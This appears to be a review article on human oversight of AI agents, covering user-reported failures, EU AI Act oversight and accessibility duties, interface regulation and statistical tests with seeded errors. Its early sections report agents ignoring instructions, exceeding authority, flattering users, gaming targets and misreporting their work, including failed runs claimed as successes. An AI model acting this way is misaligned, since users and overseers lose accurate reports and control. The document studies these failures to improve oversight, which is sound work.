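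Participants' comments help explain the weaker effect on correction. Whether they intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for judgement. Even a good plan doesn't alert them when that moment arrives. No strategy received participants' highest ratings on every measure, and 48 people is a small sample for comparing four strategies.

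### What users say goes wrong

People who set limits need to know what usually goes wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect or want. With the help of an AI model, they found 6,623 examples and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

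| Group | Share of examples | One user's account |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted resources or stopped too early | 29.0% | Used an AI model on each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have done |
| Departed from instructions, the plan or changed circumstances | 26.8% | Did something else after the user approved the plan |
| Misreported its work, tools, sources or surroundings | 17.3% | Said it couldn't send email although it had access to Gmail |
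| Misjudged its authority | 15.7% | Rewrote a text when the user wanted only advice |
| Flattered the user or was overconfident | 6.8% | Agreed with all feedback |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | Revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Met a target but missed its purpose | 1.9% | Marked support tickets as resolved before customers confirmed it |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running AI models, and people tend to write about what annoys them. In a check against human judgement, the classifier was usually right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

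A check on single actions can miss cases like those in the largest group. In one account, an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. No single apology is dangerous, so the check would have nothing to block. A limit on the whole task, such as an hour or €5, would end the loop without anyone having to recognise it.

The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated short descriptions of five types of failure. Users tended to expect the failures they considered most serious, such as bypassing security controls, to be the hardest to notice. These are opinions about written scenarios, but they suggest that people would not want to rely on their own vigilance to catch the worst failures.

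Changing the instructions was the most common longer-term remedy users proposed, at 36%, but 13% of the failures in the Reddit posts involved an agent ignoring an explicit instruction. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one favoured new instructions or more checking. Experience doesn't necessarily lead people to choose the more dependable control, such as the read-only access that would have saved Summer Yue's email.

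Mittal and colleagues propose organising the interface around the user's "mandate", meaning what the user authorised and how they expect the agent to do it. Before an important task, the agent would preview the whole process so the user could correct any misinterpretation. During the work, the interface would group actions by goal and ask the user about changes to the agreed terms. Afterwards, it would show evidence the system recorded, such as screenshots.

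For a hotel booking, the screen might show "refundable room, under €150, near the station" and keep each condition visible. If only nonrefundable rooms remained, the traveller would decide whether to change that condition instead of approving a series of clicks. This seems a better use of their attention. The traveller would also see where the work differed from the plan, which matters because there is evidence that agents' reports can resemble the plan most when the work has departed from it.

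Nobody has tested this interface, and its weak point is that the agent may not recognise when the terms have changed. An agent that doesn't realise a room is nonrefundable won't ask about it. Agents are also poor at reporting failure. In tests for *CURA* (2026), which proposes an alarm that runs outside the agent, 90% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming success. Where possible, the interface should therefore take the room's terms from the booking page rather than from the agent's summary.

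### The difficulty of writing limits in advance

When people set limits before an agent starts, they don't have to rush to find a button while it is deleting email. A person who uses a screen reader can take an hour to set the limits, someone with a tremor can correct a slip, and someone working in a second language can ask a colleague about a word.

People who set limits have to foresee the situations those limits must cover. Suppose a traveller allows up to €150 a night, and the agent finds a room for €145 plus a €10 city tax. The rule doesn't specify whether the tax counts, so it's unclear whether the room is allowed. If the traveller also forgot to require free cancellation, the agent could follow every rule and still book the wrong room.

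People who write rules from memory can miss failures they would recognise from a description. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 users to describe a failure from experience, only about half gave a specific case, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. After users read descriptions of the types, at least some of them recognised each one. A settings page could therefore include questions about common problems ("May the agent spend more if the price changes?") instead of an empty text box.

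Setting technical limits also requires technical vocabulary. Claude Code's users can tell the automated check which web domains, cloud storage and code-hosting organisations to trust. An office manager may know exactly which information must stay inside the company but not which storage address holds it. By default, the check trusts only the project the user is working in. This protects people who never open the settings, but it can't account for a rule that only the office's staff know.

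The people in Yan's study who mostly chose "ask" for their standing rules may have been sensible, because a rule is hard to judge without examples. An interface could provide some by showing what a proposed rule would have allowed or blocked over the previous week.

The person who sets the limits may not be the one harmed if those limits are wrong. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger never approved a plan and may never learn which rule allowed the cancellation.

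### Whether to replace, redesign or withhold

People who agree that routine approval works badly still disagree about what to do instead. Some would replace it with automated checks, as Anthropic has largely done. The best argument for this is that careful human review is seldom the realistic alternative, since many users approve nearly everything and others turn off the prompts altogether. Automated checks don't get tired, and even one that misses some dangerous actions is much better than either of these.

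Setting plans and limits in advance opens oversight to people who find constant prompts slow, tiring or inaccessible. But somebody still has to write the limits and handle the exceptions, which is harder than answering the average prompt. A beginner may be well protected until the software blocks three actions in a row, and then face a question that only an engineer could answer. An employer could send such questions to a specialist, but a person working at home has nobody to send them to.

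Mitchell and colleagues would instead redesign the work to keep people mentally engaged. Their strongest argument is that nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do, so no set of rules or tests will cover every failure. Someone must be able to judge unexpected cases, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens that ability.

The proposals include limits on an agent's autonomy and automatic checks of anything that needs no judgement. People would then review related actions as a group and answer questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Employers would enforce breaks and watch for warning signs, such as reviews that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. Breaks and later audits have the advantage of still helping when the overseer is too tired to judge well.

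The disagreement with the first position is therefore mostly about what people should do once software handles the routine checks. There is still no evidence that the proposed package improves detection, and the evidence of lasting skill loss is mixed. A person working alone also couldn't use much of the package, and extra questions may burden people who read slowly.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where users presumably knew their subject well. According to the Social Science Research Council, they found that effective oversight requires understanding the system, seeing its actions, having meaningful control and intervening in time. They argue against leaving all of this to the individual user. This gives companies a reason to build good defaults and support into their products, since many users have no employer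 to provide them.

The third position is to withhold autonomy where oversight can't work. The central argument, from *AI Agents Under EU Law*, is that if an action is irreversible and could leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, somebody has to be able to intervene in time, because reviewing it afterwards is not enough. If nobody can intervene in time, an approval button mainly determines who is blamed if something goes wrong.

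Anthropic's automated checks let through about one dangerous command in nine. That error rate may be tolerable for files with a backup, but not for payments that nobody can recover. The agent could prepare such a payment and leave a person to make it. A more flexible approach, which the blogger Changkun attributes to Feng, McDonald and Zhang, would give agents "autonomy certificates" that cap how independently they may act.

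Withholding autonomy is the least demanding option for the overseer, because a person doesn't need fast reactions or technical knowledge to supervise an action the agent can't take. But it also removes help that some people need more than others. The blind and low-vision participants in the Morae field study completed more tasks with an agent than with a screen reader alone. A blanket ban on agents filling in medical or banking forms would be a greater loss for them than for a sighted person who can complete the form in five minutes.

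The choice can differ between actions within one job. For the agent that prepares housing-benefit decisions, software could block access to other claimants' files, since this requires no judgement about the case. A caseworker could decide what to do about an unconfirmed pay period, if they handle whole claims often enough to know why it matters. The agent could draft a refusal but not be able to send it, because a family might lose its home before anyone reviewed a mistaken refusal.

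## Legal duties and tests of whether an interface works

An office can choose to let its housing-benefit agent draft refusals but not send them. In the European Union, the office and the agent's supplier will also have legal duties, most of which apply to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as "high-risk". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not automatically high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas. The benefits agent would probably qualify because these areas include access to essential services, but an agent that books hotels would not.

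### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

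In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 26 and the accessibility duty in Article 16(l) together address permission, operation and detection, though not equally well.

| Question | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
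|---|---|---|
| May the overseer intervene? | The overseer has the necessary authority and can disregard, override or reverse an output | Whether an employer may make overriding slow or unpopular |
| Can they operate the control? | A "stop" button or similar procedure brings the system to a halt in a safe state, and the system meets accessibility requirements | How fast the stop must be, and whose access counts |
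| Do they catch the problem? | The overseer can understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias | How many errors they should catch |

The duty on automation bias is weak because it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of a tendency to over-rely on the system. An on-screen warning might satisfy it, but the non-programmers in Virk and Liu's study often missed critical flaws in AI-written analyses even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes.

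The "safe state" is a more useful idea. For the benefits agent, it might mean that no letter goes out and existing payments continue. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent that takes irreversible actions may have no safe state to return to, so a provider would have to prevent those actions instead of relying on the stop button.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. If the interface shows the second person that a colleague has already confirmed the match, the second check may add very little.

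Under the Act, deployers must follow the instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which suggests that they are expected to implement them. The gap between providers' and deployers' duties therefore looks narrower than Gardhouse and colleagues argue. They say that providers must design for oversight but deployers have no clear duty to put complex oversight measures into practice. The larger gap is that neither article specifies a result that oversight must achieve, so a provider and a deployer could each do what the text describes while the caseworker misses most of the agent's errors.

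### Whose screen has to be accessible

Article 16(l) requires providers to make sure high-risk systems meet the accessibility requirements of two earlier EU directives. This requirement is binding, although Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Act's provisions on equal access as mostly non-binding. It is less clear whether the requirement protects both a blind claimant who receives the benefits agent's decision and a blind caseworker who supervises the agent.

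The wording favours the caseworker. Article 16(l) applies to the system as a whole, and Article 14 treats interface tools as part of the system's design. Recital 80, which explains the purpose of the duty, calls for providers to design in full and equal access for everyone "potentially affected by or using AI technologies", and a caseworker who supervises the agent is using it. The law firm Hogan Lovells also reads the duty broadly, as more than a cross-reference to existing accessibility law, because providers must reflect that law in the system's design.

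A narrower reading is possible because the directives cover only certain products, services and websites, and "in accordance with" may import those limits. The Council of the EU describes the European Accessibility Act as covering key products and services, such as phones, payment terminals and consumer banking, and the other directive as covering public-sector websites and apps. A bank's internal screen for checking loan decisions is not a consumer service, but the public-sector directive extends to newer intranet sites, such as those a benefits office might use. Under the narrow reading, a blind benefits caseworker might have a right to an accessible oversight screen while a blind loan officer did not.

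The broad reading seems better, since a duty limited to what the directives already cover would add little to them. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and no court has had to decide the question because Article 16(l) does not apply yet. Even if a court adopted the broad reading, its ruling would settle only whether people must be able to access the interface, not whether they can use it to find an error.

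The Act requires a provider's instructions to report, when appropriate, how well the system performs for the groups of people on whom it is used, but it does not require the provider to report how well different groups of overseers can supervise the system.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

EU lawmakers postponed these duties in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Articles 14, 16 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

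If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that sold a recruitment tool in early 2027 could therefore keep its old oversight screen indefinitely. The text doesn't specify whether a better screen would count as a significant change. If it did, the company would have a reason not to improve the screen.

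The Digital Omnibus also softened a rule that is not limited to high-risk systems. Employers that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to help staff develop it.

The European standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, is meant to turn Article 14 into something a company can follow. The German standards body, DIN, published a draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to the British standards body's notice, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the document contains requirements and guidance for any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer that assigns the overseers is therefore a secondary reader, unless it also supplies the system.

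The European standards organisations may skip the usual final vote on their AI standards if the public enquiry goes well. In that case, CEN and CENELEC (2025) say they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A comment that the standard neglects screen-reader users could be accepted and still not change the first edition. The first standard they approved to support the Act, in June 2026, was on quality management. Until the oversight standard is ready, companies can consult national guidance, such as the guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

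### US disability law and a proposal to regulate interfaces

American law is clearer about the screens workers use. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to give employees with disabilities, such as a blind caseworker, access to information comparable to what their colleagues have, unless this would be an undue burden. It covers software that agencies buy as well as software they build, so suppliers that want federal customers have a reason to make their oversight screens accessible.

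The Americans with Disabilities Act requires private employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable accommodations for qualified workers, unless this would cause undue hardship. EU employment law has a similar rule, which the AI Act leaves in place. Accommodation can solve problems that no general standard anticipates, such as one person's need for a dedicated stop switch. But it usually starts with a request from the worker, and the employer may be unable to repair software that another company controls, so the employer's duty does not replace a duty on the software's maker.

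None of these rules does much for someone at home with a general-purpose agent. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose regulating the interfaces of agents directly, as governments already do when they require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. From 22 existing systems, they derived six features that a law could require:

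- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent and taking over
- a mode that makes the user watch while the agent handles sensitive information
- rules that the user can set
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit
- a display of whether the agent is confined to a sandbox, and whether the sandbox is holding

Legal duties would start with the features that companies have least reason to offer. Many companies already show an agent's reasoning because customers like it, but few show whether the sandbox has leaked. This order is sensible, and it also helps that an outsider can inspect a screen more easily than an AI model.

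A required feature may change nothing. Feng and colleagues accept that a trace may not reflect what the agent did and that a person in watch mode may not be paying attention. They also recommend testing how rules requiring such features affect users. That recommendation deserves more weight than the list of features, because much of the evidence on displays and prompts shows that people miss errors even with the feature in front of them. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

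In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe regulators' choice between checklists, which are simple but may not be effective, and tests with real overseers, which take a lot of resources and have to cover many settings. Regulators could reasonably use checklists for facts that an inspector can verify in a minute, such as whether a keyboard user can reach the stop button, and use tests with people only to find out whether overseers can detect problems.

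### Deciding who does what

A test can't measure whether overseers do their job until somebody has defined it. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this. It asks an organisation to describe the task and its risks, the people responsible for oversight, their skills and authority, the signals they receive, how they decide, and what they can do. The organisation fills it in separately for oversight of single outputs in real time, of the system's behaviour over many cases, and of compliance with rules. For the benefits agent, an invented and much shortened version might look like this:

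| | Caseworker | Technical team | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Payslip dates and unconfirmed items in one claim | Documents that failed to open, across all claims | Complaints and a monthly sample of decisions |
| Decision | Is the evidence good enough to decide this claim? | Are failures common enough to affect decisions? | Is the office following its own rules? |
| Intervention | Return the claim or stop the payment | Pause the agent and repair the fault | Order a suspension or retraining |
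| Passes problems to | Technical team | Compliance officer | Head of the office |

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other, as the caseworker and the engineer might do with the payslip that wouldn't open. The template can reveal this kind of gap before anyone is harmed, but it records what people are supposed to do, so a completed form isn't evidence that they catch errors.

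### A test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault placed in the agent's work to test whether overseers catch it. For the benefits agent, testers could take past claims, remove personal details and plant errors in some, such as a four-weekly payslip that the agent treats as monthly. They would mix these with sound claims, give them to caseworkers as part of a normal day, and block any resulting payment or letter from going out.

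Each caseworker should use their own screen reader, magnifier or switch, with their own settings. A blind person who borrows a laboratory computer with unfamiliar speech settings will look slower than they are. The test should also run through ordinary working hours, including the end of a shift, because the performance of a rested volunteer with nothing else to do is of little use in predicting how a tired employee with a quota will perform.

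Testing an interface under realistic conditions takes time. If testers plant an error in one claim in 50 and a caseworker handles 20 claims a day, the caseworker will encounter one planted error every two and a half days, or ten in five working weeks. Testers can speed this up by planting more errors, but caseworkers who find an error in every other claim will start to expect them.

The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases that the overseer wrongly rejects. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, a field that combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

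d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, where 50% becomes 0. Suppose caseworkers with screen A catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of sound claims, while those with screen B catch 80% and wrongly reject 40%. Then d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 for A and 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 for B. Screen B has made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good claims from bad. In 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, B would catch four more errors than A (16 instead of 12) and delay 294 more sound claims (392 instead of 98). An office might still choose B if a missed error did enough harm, but it should know how many more sound claims B would delay.

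Measuring how long it takes to stop an agent requires a separate exercise, with a simulated agent that keeps acting until someone halts it. Timing should start when the first sign of trouble reaches the overseer, in whatever form they use, and end with the agent's last action. Some people will never press Stop, and leaving them out of the average makes the interface look faster than it is. It is better to report how many people stopped the agent within a set time, such as 10 seconds.

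Testers should also ask overseers how confident they are in some of their decisions. They should ask about sound claims as well as faulty ones, so that the question doesn't reveal the error. High confidence after a missed error suggests that the overseer would not have asked for help. Testers can measure workload with a standard questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, but they need to report it alongside detection rates, because the route suggestions in the Army study made the job feel easier without helping people find more targets.

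When someone misses an error, the testers need to find out why. Gaube and colleagues list conditions that testers can use as questions. Was the relevant information available? Did the person notice it and interpret it correctly? Could they act, and was a suitable intervention possible? Suppose a blind caseworker approves a claim based on last year's payslip. If the screen marked the old date only in orange, the caseworker never received that information, and training would be the wrong remedy. A better label for screen readers wouldn't help if they heard the date but thought it didn't matter.

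### How many people a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new screen raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%. It gives each screen to a separate group, and each person meets one seeded error. By convention, the test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference this large if it exists, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

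n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives

n = (1.96 × 0.707 + 0.84 × 0.693)² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 97

The company needs about 97 people per group, or 194 in total. Many studies of oversight interfaces have between 10 and 40. The same approximation shows how likely they would be to find this difference:

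| People in the whole study | People per group | Chance of finding the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 9% |
| 20 | 10 | about 14% |
| 40 | 20 | about 24% |
| 194 | 97 | about 80% |

A study with 20 people in each of two groups would miss a real improvement of 20 percentage points about three times in four, so "no significant difference" from a study of that size is very weak evidence that two screens are equally good. A significant result would exaggerate this improvement, because a difference has to reach about 31 points to be significant with so few people.

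Giving each person several errors helps, but less than it seems, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. The number of independent observations that the data are worth is roughly

people × errors each ÷ [1 + (errors each − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between one person's results. If 20 people each meet ten errors and r is 0.2, their 200 decisions are worth about 71 independent ones. With 28 people per group, the test would reach the equivalent of 97. Letting every person use both screens, in random order, usually reduces the number further, since it compares people with themselves. This works for comparing screens but not for comparing blind and sighted overseers.

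Showing that two groups do about equally well is harder still. If blind and sighted overseers both really detect 60% of errors, a test with one error per person would need nearly 300 people per group to show that the blind overseers' rate is no more than 10 points lower (with 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance level). Few employers have that many blind caseworkers, so researchers would have to pool results from many workplaces.

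Small studies are much better at finding barriers than at estimating percentages. The chance that at least one of n participants meets a barrier that affects a share p of users is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten participants, the chance is 97% for a barrier that affects three users in ten, and 40% for one that affects one in twenty. If a single participant can't reach the Refuse button by keyboard, the designer has enough evidence to fix it. The studies of eight or ten blind users are therefore most valuable for the barriers they found, and their percentages deserve much less trust.

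### Seeded errors may not resemble real ones

Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and the worst failures may be ones nobody expected. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, or may make people suspicious, as with the programmer who sensed "a trap in the questions".

The difference between seeded and real errors matters most when an office uses the test to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose caseworkers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%, and also find 9 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, and 6 got through. If they catch only 30% of real errors, there were 30, and 21 got through.

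Offices can reduce this problem by copying errors from past complaints, appeals and incident logs, with the same mix of easy and hard cases. They can also have a specialist re-examine a random sample of the claims that caseworkers approved, and check whether the errors found there resemble the seeded ones. This won't reveal errors that the specialist also misses, so a seeded test is more reliable for comparing two screens than for measuring how safe either one is. Even the comparison can fail if the errors favor one screen, for example if they are software failures that only one screen marks in red. Without such a test, though, offices usually just assume that overseers catch errors because it is their job.

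### Results by group could be used against people

The other objection is that employers might use the results against the people tested. If a test shows that screen-reader users catch fewer errors, a manager could move them to other work. In an office with two blind caseworkers, a result for "screen-reader users" effectively identifies them. Workers who fear this may decline to take part or may not disclose a disability.

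Reporting results without separating groups can also hide failures. Suppose 95 sighted overseers catch 60% of errors and five blind overseers catch none because the warning never reaches their screen readers. The average is 57%, which doesn't show that the interface has failed five people completely. Those five would probably get the blame for the errors they missed.

The best reply is to treat the test as a test of the interface. The provider would treat a gap between groups as a defect, and would investigate and repair it before testing again. Outside researchers could recruit volunteers from several employers, withhold individual results from managers and leave out figures for very small groups. The law in the United States also offers some protection, because an employer generally can't use a test that screens out people with disabilities unless the test is related to the job and consistent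 with business necessity.

These safeguards don't remove the conflict, because some gaps may remain after a redesign. A person who needs 15 seconds to select Stop may be unable to limit the damage from an agent that acts twice a second. Before concluding that the person can't do the job, an employer should try slowing the agent, holding its actions for approval or pairing the person with a colleague. If the employer still has to judge whether someone can supervise a dangerous system, it should test that individual with their own equipment and against the same standard as everyone else. It can't judge an individual by a group average, since some screen-reader users will catch more errors than most of their sighted colleagues.
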